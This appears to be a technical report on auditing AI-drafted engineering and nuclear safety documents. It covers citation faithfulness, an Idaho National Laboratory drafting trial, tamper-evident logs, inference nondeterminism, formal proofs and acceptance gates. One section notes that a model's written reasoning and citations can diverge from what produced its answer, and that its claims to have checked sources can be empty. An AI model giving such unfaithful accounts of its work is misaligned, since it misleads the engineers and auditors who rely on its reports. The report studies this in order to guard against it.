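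The example shows only that the list of citations was a poor guide to which documents the wording was sensitive to. It would be wrong to infer that seven uncited documents supplied the fact. Removing almost any document changed most of the text, and the formula counts new wording as influence even if the conclusion stays the same. The mean influence of the ten documents was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, for a total of about 9.7. Nine documents can contribute at most 9, so even the "weak" cited document must have scored at least about 0.7.

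Faizan and Alharthi did not measure influence for their full set of 7,405 questions because each would have needed eleven runs. On that set, the average score for citing the right documents was 72%, but only 54% of the answers were right. Eleven runs are too many for every sentence of a safety document, but practical for the few numbers that determine a part's thickness.

A simpler option for those numbers is to use a script instead of the model. The script can read the load from the database, insert it into the report and record the query. The GKN Aerospace study did part of this with its database lookup for titanium, where the call was recorded but the model still wrote the sentence.

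### A reactor safety chapter from a controlled library

Idaho National Laboratory tried retrieval on a nuclear safety document and published a report of the trial in February 2026 (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*). The document was a preliminary safety analysis for DOME, a test facility inside the containment building of a former reactor. DOME can host experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat, and the team assumed it would house a hypothetical high-temperature gas reactor. The AI system drafted the first chapter, which describes the plant and site and gives an overview of the safety case.

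The drafting tool was a pre-release Microsoft product in which several AI agents divide up the research, writing and review. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because the government cloud did not yet offer anything much newer. The team uploaded a library of system design descriptions, engineering calculations, hazard evaluations and guidance documents. They also built a live link to the project's data hub, where the laboratory keeps its authoritative design data.

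For one section, on the plant's major structures, the team gave the same prompt to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2) and to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored all three drafts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Quality | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |

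ChatGPT's draft tied with Claude's for the highest correctness score but scored lowest for traceability. It ended with a list of source documents but did not link individual statements to them. The Microsoft tool's draft named documents in the text, so it scored higher for traceability than ChatGPT's despite its errors. Claude's draft gave a document and section number for each piece of technical information. A checker would probably need much longer to confirm ChatGPT's draft than Claude's.

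In one error, the Microsoft tool misstated how much the containment building may leak. The design document sets a limit of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a pressure of 10 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The draft gave 10,500, which no source document supports, so a building that leaked 8,000 would meet the draft's limit despite exceeding the real one. Both chatbots gave the right figure. Anyone who opened the design document would have found the mistake at once, but nothing in the draft's sentence suggested a need to check.

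Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. The chapter described features of other reactor types, including boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which the safety case for this design does not rely on. The chapter also gave a power of 600 megawatts, thirty times the maximum that DOME can host. One reviewer suspected that the model was generalizing from larger gas reactors. If so, the model showed the same reliance on memory that Abbas and colleagues measured, and a controlled library did not prevent it.

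The library also had gaps. Some values did not exist yet for the hypothetical reactor. Others were in tables and figures, which the embedding model could not process, so the search did not cover everything in the library's documents. The finished chapter also contained leftover prompt instructions and fragments of conversation between the agents.

The team then varied five retrieval settings, one at a time, and compared the drafts of the same section. One setting was the minimum relevance a chunk needed before the software would pass it to the model. At 20%, the draft gained plausible nuclear features with no clear basis in the sources. At 100%, it stayed close to the sources but lost details such as the wind and snow loads. The size of the chunks mattered as well:

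- With 300 tokens per chunk, the draft went deep on the reactor building and neglected the other structures.
- With 600, it had the most standards, document numbers and design values.
- With 1,200, the baseline, it covered all the structures but in less technical detail.
- With 2,400, it repeated a passage almost word for word.

Adding one neighbouring chunk on each side of a match made the text more specific than adding none, while adding two brought in placeholders for missing dimensions. These are impressions from at most three drafts per setting, so the best values may well differ for another tool. They are still a good reason to include retrieval settings in the provenance record, because with the same library and prompt, changing a threshold that readers of the chapter would not see determined whether the wind loads appeared.

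The reviewers estimated that starting from the AI draft would take about half as long as writing the document by hand. Nobody timed the work, and the estimate does not separate editing from tracing each number back to its source. With errors like the leak limit in the text, tracing could use up much of the time saved.

The trial covered one chapter, and the scores, including Claude's encouraging perfect marks, covered only one section of it. The scoring was qualitative, and the team had no earlier chapter in the same format for comparison. The main model was old, and the government cloud planned to retire it the following month. Sinha Roy and colleagues attribute many of the faults to GPT-4o, which is plausible, but the two chatbots differed from the Microsoft tool in both software and model, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

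### Can the model's own explanation serve as the record?

Many current models generate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not be a reliable audit trail, but a firm might file it as one because it often reads like an engineer's working notes.

However, the model generates this account in the same way as it generates the answer. A citation is a very short account of this kind, and the experiments with false dates and planted words show how it can differ from what the model relied on. Longer accounts have the same weakness. Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who found that the written reasoning of two search agents did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. Abbas and colleagues describe work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who examined the internals of a model with 8 billion parameters and found that shallow heuristics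 drove its citations, in a process that ran alongside the generation of the answer.

This evidence comes from fairly small open models and general questions, so it does not settle how often a leading model's reasoning on a stress calculation would mislead. But it does show that an auditor can't assume the stated reasoning matches what produced the answer. The auditor may also get only a summary of the reasoning, which is one step further from what produced the answer. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), for example, is based on records of the prompt, the raw response, the final answer and a "reasoning summary" for each request.

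A reasoning log is still worth keeping, partly because some of its steps can be checked independently. If a line converts 60 kips to 267 kN, a checker can redo the conversion, and the result is useful whether or not that line influenced the final answer. After a failure, an investigator can also use the log to identify an input that may have caused it, then test this by changing that input and running the request again.

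An AI's admission of a problem deserves more weight than its reassurance. One of the Idaho drafts contained a note that dimensions were still "to be confirmed" from a named calculation, which gives a reviewer something specific to check. In the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the planted value and the original in about a quarter of all cases, with a warning that the source looked wrong. The warning was correct, because the researchers had falsified the source. Reviewers should disregard a line such as "checked against the current load table" unless separate evidence shows that the check took place.

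The software around the model can provide evidence of where a statement came from. In Souza and colleagues' system, a wrapper records every prompt, response and setting, regardless of what the model generates about its own work. If the model's reasoning mentions revision C of the load table but the software recorded only a query for revision B, the checker knows to trust the software's record.

### Protecting the record

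Somebody can still alter a software log after it is written, by accident or on purpose. A cryptographic *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, offers some protection. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits however long the file is. Changing a single digit in a load table gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

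A *digital signature* connects a hash to a person or an organization. The signer produces it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry, so they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the edit. An outsider who had kept a recent hash would notice the rewrite, but a firm that holds the only copy could rewrite the whole log undetected.

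An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable inventory of the components behind an AI output, modelled on the parts lists that software companies already keep. The version in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) has fields for the training data, the run-time settings, and hashes of the model file, the software environment and each output. Radanliev and colleagues warn that an attacker could forge the inventory if it has no signatures or protected log.

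For the steel rod, these records would support some conclusions and leave others open:

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the load table | The archived file is identical to the one the script read | Whether 60 kN was correct or current |
| Engineer's digital signature | Someone with the engineer's key signed this exact calculation | Whether the engineer checked it, or a thief had the key |
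| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since an outsider noted a hash | Whether the software logged every event |
| AI bill of materials | Which model, settings and software the firm recorded | Whether that combination gives correct stresses |

Radanliev and colleagues tested their inventory on a simulated workflow that used a conventional machine-learning model to predict cancer outcomes. They could copy and hash that model. A firm that rents a language model over the internet can't do this, because the provider keeps the model file. The firm can record only the name and version the provider gives, and has to trust that the model behind the name has not changed.

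None of these methods shows which text influenced an answer. Faizan and Alharthi point out that uncited passages can shape the result even when every document in a pipeline is authentic and every citation refers to a passage the system retrieved. Idaho's figure of 10,500 could appear in a signed chapter next to a hashed copy of the design document, which gives 5,500, and every cryptographic check would pass. The hash would at least guarantee that a checker ten years later would see the same design document that was in the library when the AI system wrote the draft.

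## Does the same request have to give the same answer?

An auditor who doubts an AI-drafted calculation might start by sending the same request again, and the new draft will probably differ from the old one. Sinha Roy and colleagues called the output of their Idaho trial "not reproducible or predictable" and blamed the stochastic nature of AI. Chance is only one of the causes, and engineers who control the model can remove most of them, though doing so has drawbacks.

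### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model's output varies partly by design, because the software picks each token partly at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often it picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one. A firm can also keep the random picks but fix the *seed*, the starting number from which the computer generates them. With either method, the text would be the same each time if the model computed the same probabilities.

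The probabilities can change because computers round as they add. In double precision, the usual number format for engineering calculations, the order of a sum affects the answer:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

None of these decimals has an exact binary form. On the top line, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, and the excess remains after the last addition. On the bottom line, 0.2 + 0.3 rounds to exactly 0.5, so there is no excess to carry forward.

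An error in the sixteenth digit rarely matters in a stress calculation. But language models often work with 16-bit numbers that hold only two or three significant digits, and they add thousands of products to compute a single value. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap their order and change which one the software picks at temperature zero.

Each token a model generates depends on the text before it, so one changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server that was also handling other requests. The first few hundred tokens of the two answers to each request typically matched, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost nothing in common.

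Other users' requests can affect the answer because a server processes several requests together, as a *batch*. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the serving software divides up each sum partly according to the batch size. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identified changing batch sizes as the main cause of variation at temperature zero. Many people had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work, but the lab pointed out that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and return the same bits each time. In that sense, the server is deterministic given all the requests it receives, but a single user can't see or control other users' requests.

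The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so answers can differ in wording without disagreeing on the facts.

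### The fix and its price

The lab rewrote three kinds of kernel so that each request's sums always run in the same order, whatever the batch size, a property called *batch invariance*. For example, one operation combines values from all the earlier tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the usual software might split the work into four blocks of 250, or into a different number of blocks when the server is busier. The lab fixed the block size at 256, so 1,000 tokens always split into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

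The deterministic software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on this idea. Estimates of the slowdown vary widely with the model and the load. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's overhead at about 34%, while *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. A single request that needs a deterministic answer can also slow the others running alongside it. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests, one of them deterministic, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

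Several systems from 2026 reduce this cost:

- Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way, then recompute it in short stretches with a fixed order of addition. If a token differs, the software goes back and continues from the last match. More than half of the requests needed no correction.
- *BlockLock* (2026) uses the standard kernels but holds the size and shape of the batch constant for the requests that need protection.
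- Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, keep the fast kernels and fix only the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel.

Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. These results come from two open models on four GPUs. Operators also have to tune Detent for the expected traffic, which took 10 to 20 minutes per workload. A firm that runs its own open model therefore now has little reason to reject identical outputs because of speed. A firm that rents a model gets identical outputs only if the provider offers them.

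A mode with "deterministic" in its name may still not produce identical bits. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores behind each token under different server conditions. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the scores always matched for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but for another, Gemma 3 4B, they matched in none of the 90 comparisons where the server had split the same prompt differently. A mismatch in the raw scores doesn't always change the text, but a firm that needs identical bits should test its own model. Qin and colleagues also built a server with a machine-checked proof that its outputs don't depend on such conditions, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

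### Hardware, inputs and updates

Batch invariance does not help when the rerun uses a different kind of GPU. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on one set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% between those combinations, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels for a model's largest matrix multiplications that returned identical bits on three generations of Nvidia hardware, though the rest of the model's arithmetic could still differ in principle.

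Software updates can change the arithmetic too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that two physical GPUs of the same type gave identical results, but a major update of Nvidia's software libraries changed the same model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

Inputs can also change without anybody noticing. One of Cooper and colleagues' models had a template that inserts the current date into every prompt. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the date change alone made outputs diverge on up to 37.6% of the prompts. This looked like a hardware fault until the team held the date constant. An agent that searches a document library or queries a database has many more inputs that can change unnoticed. Some of these changes should affect the answer. If revision C of the load table raises the load on the steel rod from 60 to 120 kN, it would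 be dangerous for the system to still return 191 MPa.

A provider may also replace the model. Some model names always refer to the latest version. A firm can usually avoid the change by requesting a specific dated version, which is called *pinning*, but only until the provider withdraws that version. GPT-4o was due to be retired from the government cloud on March 31, 2026, after which anyone repeating the Idaho trial there would have needed its replacement, GPT-5.1. They would also have had trouble identifying the drafting tool, which had no version number. Sinha Roy and colleagues could identify it only by the date they copied its code, January 23, 2026.

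### Four grades of repeatability

"Repeatable" can mean several things, and they differ a lot in cost. For the steel rod, with its limit of 237 MPa, they look like this:

| Grade | Example | Main cost | Main engineering use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every character of the draft is the same | Control of the model, software and hardware, and some speed | Finding faults in the system, detecting silent changes, proving which model ran |
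| Same result within a tolerance | One run gives 191.0 MPa and another 190.9 | Choosing a tolerance and comparing results | Independent recalculation |
| Same accept-or-reject outcome | 191 and 199 MPa both pass | Fixed acceptance criteria, and care near the limit | Decisions to release a design |
| Reconstruction from the log | The file shows the prompt, load table, model, response and check | Storage and discipline | Audits and accident investigations |

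Xin and colleagues' results show that an answer is much easier to repeat than the exact text. They gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a model on a standard server at three levels of load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. A firm that required identical text would have had to explain 790 discrepancies, nearly all of them harmless. The 33 changed answers do matter, because they depended on how busy the server was.

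Two results that agree within a tolerance can still lead to different decisions. Stresses of 236.8 and 237.2 MPa differ by less than 0.2%, but one passes and the other fails because the limit lies between them. When a result is that close to the limit, an engineer needs to look at the inputs and the margin, not just rerun the model.

Unlike the other grades, reconstruction doesn't require the model to repeat anything. If the log holds every response, software can play the run back step by step without the model. The log takes little storage. Cankaya cites usage figures of about 5,400 prompt tokens and 600 response tokens for an average request, which is roughly 24 kilobytes of text, so a job with a thousand requests would fill about 24 megabytes. Similarly, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues require runs to be "reproducible or cause-attributable", so two runs may differ as long as an engineer can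 find out why.

Playback shows only what happened. To learn what would have happened with a different input, somebody has to run the model again.

### Keeping the model and proving that it ran

The surest way to have the same model in ten years is to keep a copy. Developers of open-weight models publish the *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The firm also has to archive the serving software, the libraries and the settings. Cankaya lists what somebody needs to rebuild a past run bit for bit on a standard server:

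- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the compressed or uncompressed form that ran
- how the server divided the model among several GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Recording the batch size adds only one whole number per step to the log, and this isn't necessary on a batch-invariant server. If the model uses random sampling, the log must also include the sampling settings, including the seed. The method fails for a few compressed models whose kernels add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, so their output varies even under identical conditions.

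The hardware is harder to preserve, since a reactor or bridge will outlast any GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors, and used it to run a complete small model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces GPU matrix multiplications exactly on ordinary processors. Running a model this way is much slower than using a GPU, but an investigator who needs to rerun one old request can wait.

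The same technique can show which model ran. Rounding errors depend on the weights, the software and the hardware, so they act as a fingerprint. The provider logs a hash of some of the model's internal values with each answer. An auditor later recomputes the request and compares the hashes. A match is strong evidence that the stated model produced the stated output, and a mismatch means that part of the record is wrong.

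The auditor can recompute a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 gives a 96% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya designed this method for governments that don't trust each other's AI data centres, but a firm could use it to check that a supplier had not swapped an approved model for a cheaper compressed one. Compression is among the easiest changes to detect, because it alters the numbers more than most other changes do.

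However, the auditor needs the weights, so this doesn't work for a rented closed model. *Zero-knowledge proofs* may eventually solve this problem by letting a provider prove cryptographically that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret parts. Cankaya notes that these proofs have become much faster but still require deterministic computation.

### Is it enough to freeze the result?

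A language model can repeat a mistake every time it runs, just as rerunning the Sleipner analysis would have repeated its error. In Xin and colleagues' test, SGLang's deterministic mode generated the same text at every load and scored 93.6%, so it got the same 84 or so problems wrong each time. The standard server scored about the same, between 93.7% and 94.0%.

Engineers don't always give the same answer to the same request either. Someone who designed the same bracket in March and again in October would probably choose slightly different dimensions. The "do, check, approve" routine allows for this, because it requires only one design, a check that somebody can repeat, and a record of both.

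This suggests an easier approach, which is to let the AI's output vary, freeze whatever the engineers accept, and make only the check repeatable. Suppose an AI system drafts a script that calculates the stress in the rod. Once an engineer has accepted the script, the firm stores it with a hash and a version number. The stored script returns 191 MPa for 60 kN every time, even if the model would write a different one today. Tan likewise argues that whether an output is acceptable doesn't depend on whether its generator is deterministic. For a similar reason, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues keep the safety calculations in deterministic tools and use the agent only to connect them.

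Forcing the AI to give the same answer every time can even hide useful information. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and cites earlier work in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. A deterministic server would have shown only one of those results, with no sign of the spread. If five drafts of a stress report give four different values for one load, the engineer knows to check that load first.

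For releasing a finished calculation, I-beam or rod, the argument for freezing the result is convincing. It is weaker in three situations.

An exact rerun is useful, for example, when a firm investigates an error. The frozen script shows what is wrong, but not whether the AI makes that mistake in every run or once in a thousand, which the firm needs to know to decide how many other documents to recheck. If the fault is as rare as "New York City" was in the Feynman test, an investigator would need about 370 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and the original model would still have to be available. With a complete log and an archived model, one exact rerun would reproduce the fault. The investigator could then change one input at a time to find the cause.

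Design changes cause a different problem. If the load on the rod rises to 70 kN and the firm asks the AI for a new report, the new draft may differ from the old one on every page, and the checker has to start again. Making the model deterministic doesn't prevent this, because changing one digit of the input can still produce entirely different text. Having the AI write a script with the load as an input works better. The engineer then changes the load from 60 to 70 kN, reruns the frozen script and gets 223 MPa, and everything else stays the same. Where the work has to remain a document, the firm can restrict the AI to marked edits and check that the rest is unchanged.

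The argument relies on a check that gives the same verdict each time, so it fails when an AI model does the checking. In Xin and colleagues' test, server load changed the answer on 2.5% of the problems. If the same share applied to verdicts on a 400-value report, about ten of them would depend on server load. If a checker's verdicts vary and it wrongly passes a bad value one time in ten, someone who submits that value up to five times has a 41% chance of getting it through. With a deterministic checker, resubmitting a value won't change the verdict, although the checker will pass the same bad values every time. If the checker does vary, the firm should log every attempt and not let a later pass cancel an earlier failure.

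## How can an output be checked without trusting the AI that made it?

Freezing an AI-drafted script helps only if the engineer had a good reason to accept it. That reason can come from a *checker*, a procedure or program that decides whether an artefact has a stated property, regardless of who or what made it. With a good checker, an engineer doesn't need to know how often the AI makes mistakes, because the checker rejects each bad draft.

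### Why checking can be easier than generating

Suppose a pipe has to run through a crowded pump room with at least 50 mm between it and everything else. A designer may need days to find a route among thousands of possibilities, since a bend that clears a beam can bring the pipe too close to a cable tray. Once somebody proposes a route, a program can measure its distance from every object in the room model within seconds, because it only has to check that one route.

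Tan calls this the generation-verification asymmetry. Where it is missing, AI adds little. To check the stress in the steel rod, for example, a program has to divide the load by the area, which already produces the answer, so the firm may as well use that answer and leave the AI out.

A checker can be stricter than necessary and still be useful. If the pump-room program treats every cable tray as a solid box, it will reject some good routes. This wastes time, but it doesn't let a bad route through.

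Most checks on engineering work take one of four forms. *Recomputation* suits numbers and works best when the second method has little in common with the first. In Tan's study of a wing spar (the main beam inside a wing), a textbook beam formula gave a stress of 171 MPa at the spar's root. If the more detailed computer model gave a lower stress, the acceptance rule used 171 MPa instead. Recomputing only part of a result can also help. The forces at a structure's supports must balance the loads on it, so a program can add them up and catch a load that went missing, but not one that was wrong from the start.

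*Measurement against a specification* suits geometry and data files. A program opens the file the AI produced and compares hole positions, areas or units with the required values.

*Simulation* is suited to checking how something behaves over time. Engineers can test a control program by flying a simulated aircraft through thousands of gusts. The results cover only the gusts they tried, and apply to the real aircraft only to the extent that the simulated one resembles it.

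*Machine-checked proof* covers every permitted input at once. It is the most demanding of these checks, and so far it mainly suits software.

### Proving that AI-written code is correct

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, lists what a model has to produce: a program, a specification of what the program should do, and a proof that it does so. A proof assistant such as Lean then checks the proof. Lean's small core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel can therefore accept a proof it has checked without trusting the AI that wrote it.

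A team from Amazon Web Services and Case Western Reserve University tried this on a large scale. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, describe a process with several steps:

1. An AI agent wrote solutions to programming-contest problems in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.
2. A translation program turned each solution into Lean.
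3. The team ran both versions on the same test inputs and kept a pair only if the Rust outputs were correct and the Lean outputs matched them. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 got through.
4. Another agent wrote precise statements about each program, for instance that it never crashes or that it always returns the right answer.
5. A proving agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, tried to prove or disprove each statement without being able to change it.

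The system proved 1,054 (52.7%) of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes allowed for each. The other 946 do not all indicate faults in the programs, because the team deliberately asked for some false statements, such as limits that were off by one, and an attempt that runs out of time does not show whether the statement is true.

The same system did far better on existing benchmarks, proving or disproving all 189 tasks in VERINA and 597 of 600 in an industrial set. The new statements are harder partly because they concern arithmetic as computers do it. Whole numbers in Rust have a fixed size, so a sum can overflow, and a proof that the program never fails has to rule this out for every permitted input. Engineers would want that assurance for flight-control code. But these programs were short puzzle solutions without stored state, and a firm with a 53% proof rate would still need another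 way to check the rest.

The proofs also apply to the Lean translation rather than to the Rust code. Confidence in the Rust code therefore still depends partly on a finite set of tests in which the two produced matching outputs.

### A perfect proof of the wrong thing

A *formalization* is a requirement rewritten precisely enough for a program to check. A checker is *sound* if it never passes an artefact that violates the formalization. *Fidelity* is how well the formalization captures the requirement people meant. A checker can be sound even if the formalization is useless because it doesn't capture that requirement.

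*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to find the largest number in a list. Its formal specification says only that the result must not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, and a verifier will correctly confirm that it does, even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

They also measured how often a verifier accepts programs without checking that their results are right. They had Claude Opus 4.7 follow a published method for generating code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, making ten attempts at each of 164 simple programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed only lesser properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only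 1.9% had a proof tied to a definition in a separate specification.

The 1.9% figure is a little harsh, since a program can include a meaningful condition without referring to a separate definition. Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting the 99.1% as if it measured correctness. They don't blame the published method, whose instructions didn't call for meaningful conditions.

Their own system requires a link to the specification, yet on two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the programs that passed every formal check still failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or translation tools could explain some of these failures. In the rest, the specification must have left something out.

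Requirements for physical things have an additional problem, because they concern the world and a formalization concerns a model of it. Zave and Jackson argued in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), which Tan cites, that a specification satisfies the requirements only in combination with knowledge of the domain. If the steel rod is part of a walkway, people want the walkway to hold a crowd, and the formalization is that the rod's stress must not exceed 237 MPa under 60 kN. To connect the two, an engineer needs facts that appear in neither, including that the crowd will not load the rod beyond 60 kN and that the connection at the end of the rod, which was the weak point in the Kansas City hotel, is at least as strong as the rod.

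Tan lists more ordinary ways for a formalization to go wrong. The regulation may be ambiguous, or someone may miscopy a threshold. Engineers in a field may all know that a limit applies at a certain load level but never write it down. A person with the right authority can approve a formalization, but that doesn't prove it is faithful. The gap between a requirement and its formalization may disappear if the requirement is already machine-checkable, as with an official data format, but most safety requirements are written in ordinary prose.

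Fidelity can be tested, at least in part. Vempaty and colleagues describe a method from another benchmark, VeriContest, that turns the specification into a program and runs it on both correct and incorrect answers. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list is too weak if it accepts 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Structural engineers could test an acceptance rule the same way, by applying it to designs that failed in service, such as the Kansas City walkways, and adding a clause if the rule passes any of them.

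### Matching the check to the work

Few engineering jobs suit one kind of check from start to finish. Tan's framework therefore divides a job into units of work, each small enough for a single arrangement to fit:

| Arrangement | What decides acceptance | What the firm can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | A checker that examines every AI-produced artefact | Each accepted artefact meets the formalization, provided the checker is sound |
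| Calibrated statistical gate | A score, with a pass mark set from past cases whose answers are known | The error rate among accepted artefacts is below a stated limit, with stated confidence |
| Human judgement | A named, authorized person, who either accepts an AI draft or takes AI advice | Someone with authority decided, and the file shows what the AI contributed |
| Retained conventional tool | The firm's existing software | The established tool produced the result, without AI |
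| No AI | The firm's usual process | No AI material went into the result |

The firm first checks whether an existing tool does the job well enough that AI would add nothing, and if so, keeps the tool. If AI can't usefully contribute, or isn't allowed to, people do the work as before. If AI may advise but not produce the deliverable, the unit falls under human judgement. The firm looks for a gate only when an AI-produced artefact could become the deliverable. It uses a deterministic gate if a suitable checker exists. If not, it uses a statistical gate if it has the data, and otherwise has a person review the draft.

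Only checkers that already exist count. For each gate, the firm also decides in advance what happens to a rejected artefact, such as having the AI try again or an engineer take over. And it has to show that the conditions behind the claim hold before any AI takes part. Tan marks each unit "ready" or "not ready" on this basis.

The arrangements support different kinds of claims, so the framework sensibly doesn't rank them from weak to strong. A deterministic gate that checks only hole positions doesn't give better assurance than an experienced engineer who looks at the whole part.

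Dividing the work creates a risk that some of it goes unchecked. Once a gate covers the geometry, a firm may tell its reviewer to look only at what the gate leaves out, and anything assigned to neither is missed. Tan requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, but whether they do is another judgement about fidelity that no program can settle. Even if each unit passes its check, the design may not be safe, because a compliance check can run correctly on a wrong stress value from an earlier unit.

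### What a statistical gate takes

Suppose a firm has AI summarize standard inspection records for thousands of similar parts. An engineer can tell whether a summary is right, but reading every one would use up the time the AI was meant to save. The firm could instead score each summary with automatic tests, accept those above a pass mark and send the rest to an engineer.

To justify the pass mark, the firm needs a sample of summaries that engineers have already judged. The firm wants few errors among the summaries the gate accepts. It also wants the gate to accept a reasonable share of summaries, because a gate could meet the first condition by accepting nothing.

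In the simplest case, the firm fixes the pass mark in advance, and engineers find no errors in the accepted summaries they judge. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they need to judge 299 accepted summaries to be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%, and 2,995 to be as confident that it is at most 0.1%. Only accepted summaries count, so if the gate accepts 60% of all summaries, engineers have to judge about 500 to get 299. If the firm picks the pass mark using the same sample, this calculation no longer holds, and the firm needs a different statistical method.

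The score can include agreement between several AI models, but agreement proves nothing until the firm has checked it against known answers. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that the errors of more than 350 language models were substantially correlated.

Even a gate with a low error rate can leave a firm worse off than before. Tan derives a formula for the change in the share of correct results:

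change = P × (q − η − γ + ω)

P is the share of cases in which the gate accepts the AI's draft. The other terms are all shares of those accepted cases:

- q is the share that the old process would have got wrong
- η is the share that violates the formalization
- γ is the share that meets the formalization but not the real requirement
- ω is the share that violates the formalization but meets the requirement anyway

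Suppose the gate accepts 80% of the drafts, with η = 0.5% and γ = 1%, and engineers used to get 3% of those cases wrong. Leaving out ω, which can only help, the firm gains 0.8 × (3 − 0.5 − 1) = 1.2 percentage points. But a gate tends to accept the easy cases. If engineers got only 1% of those wrong, the result is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 − 1) = −0.4, so the new process could be up to 0.4 points worse. A firm that compared the gate with its engineers' overall error rate would miss this possible loss.

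With a sound deterministic checker, η and ω are both zero, so the comparison depends only on the old error rate and on fidelity. The formula assumes that rejected cases are handled as well as they were before. Like the statistical gate, it applies only to recurring work. γ is the hardest term to estimate, because nobody sees these errors until they compare the accepted work with the requirement's purpose.

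### Seventeen units of work on a wing spar

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a 2.4-metre aluminium spar segment with a fixed root, a load at the tip, four weight-saving holes and three stiffeners. Tan split the analysis into 17 units. One had a deterministic gate, and six kept conventional tools. The other ten relied on human judgement, with AI drafting material in four and giving advice in six. Before the run, Tan fixed the requirements, acceptance criteria and tool versions and recorded hashes of 61 files.

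The gate tested the program that generates the spar's geometry. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this program in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker, a reference program that Tan had adopted, or any later results. The gate ran the program, opened the resulting geometry file in a fresh process and measured the shape. Positions had to be accurate to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The geometry passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed, the AI would have had two more attempts. After that, a program written by an engineer would have had to pass the same gate.

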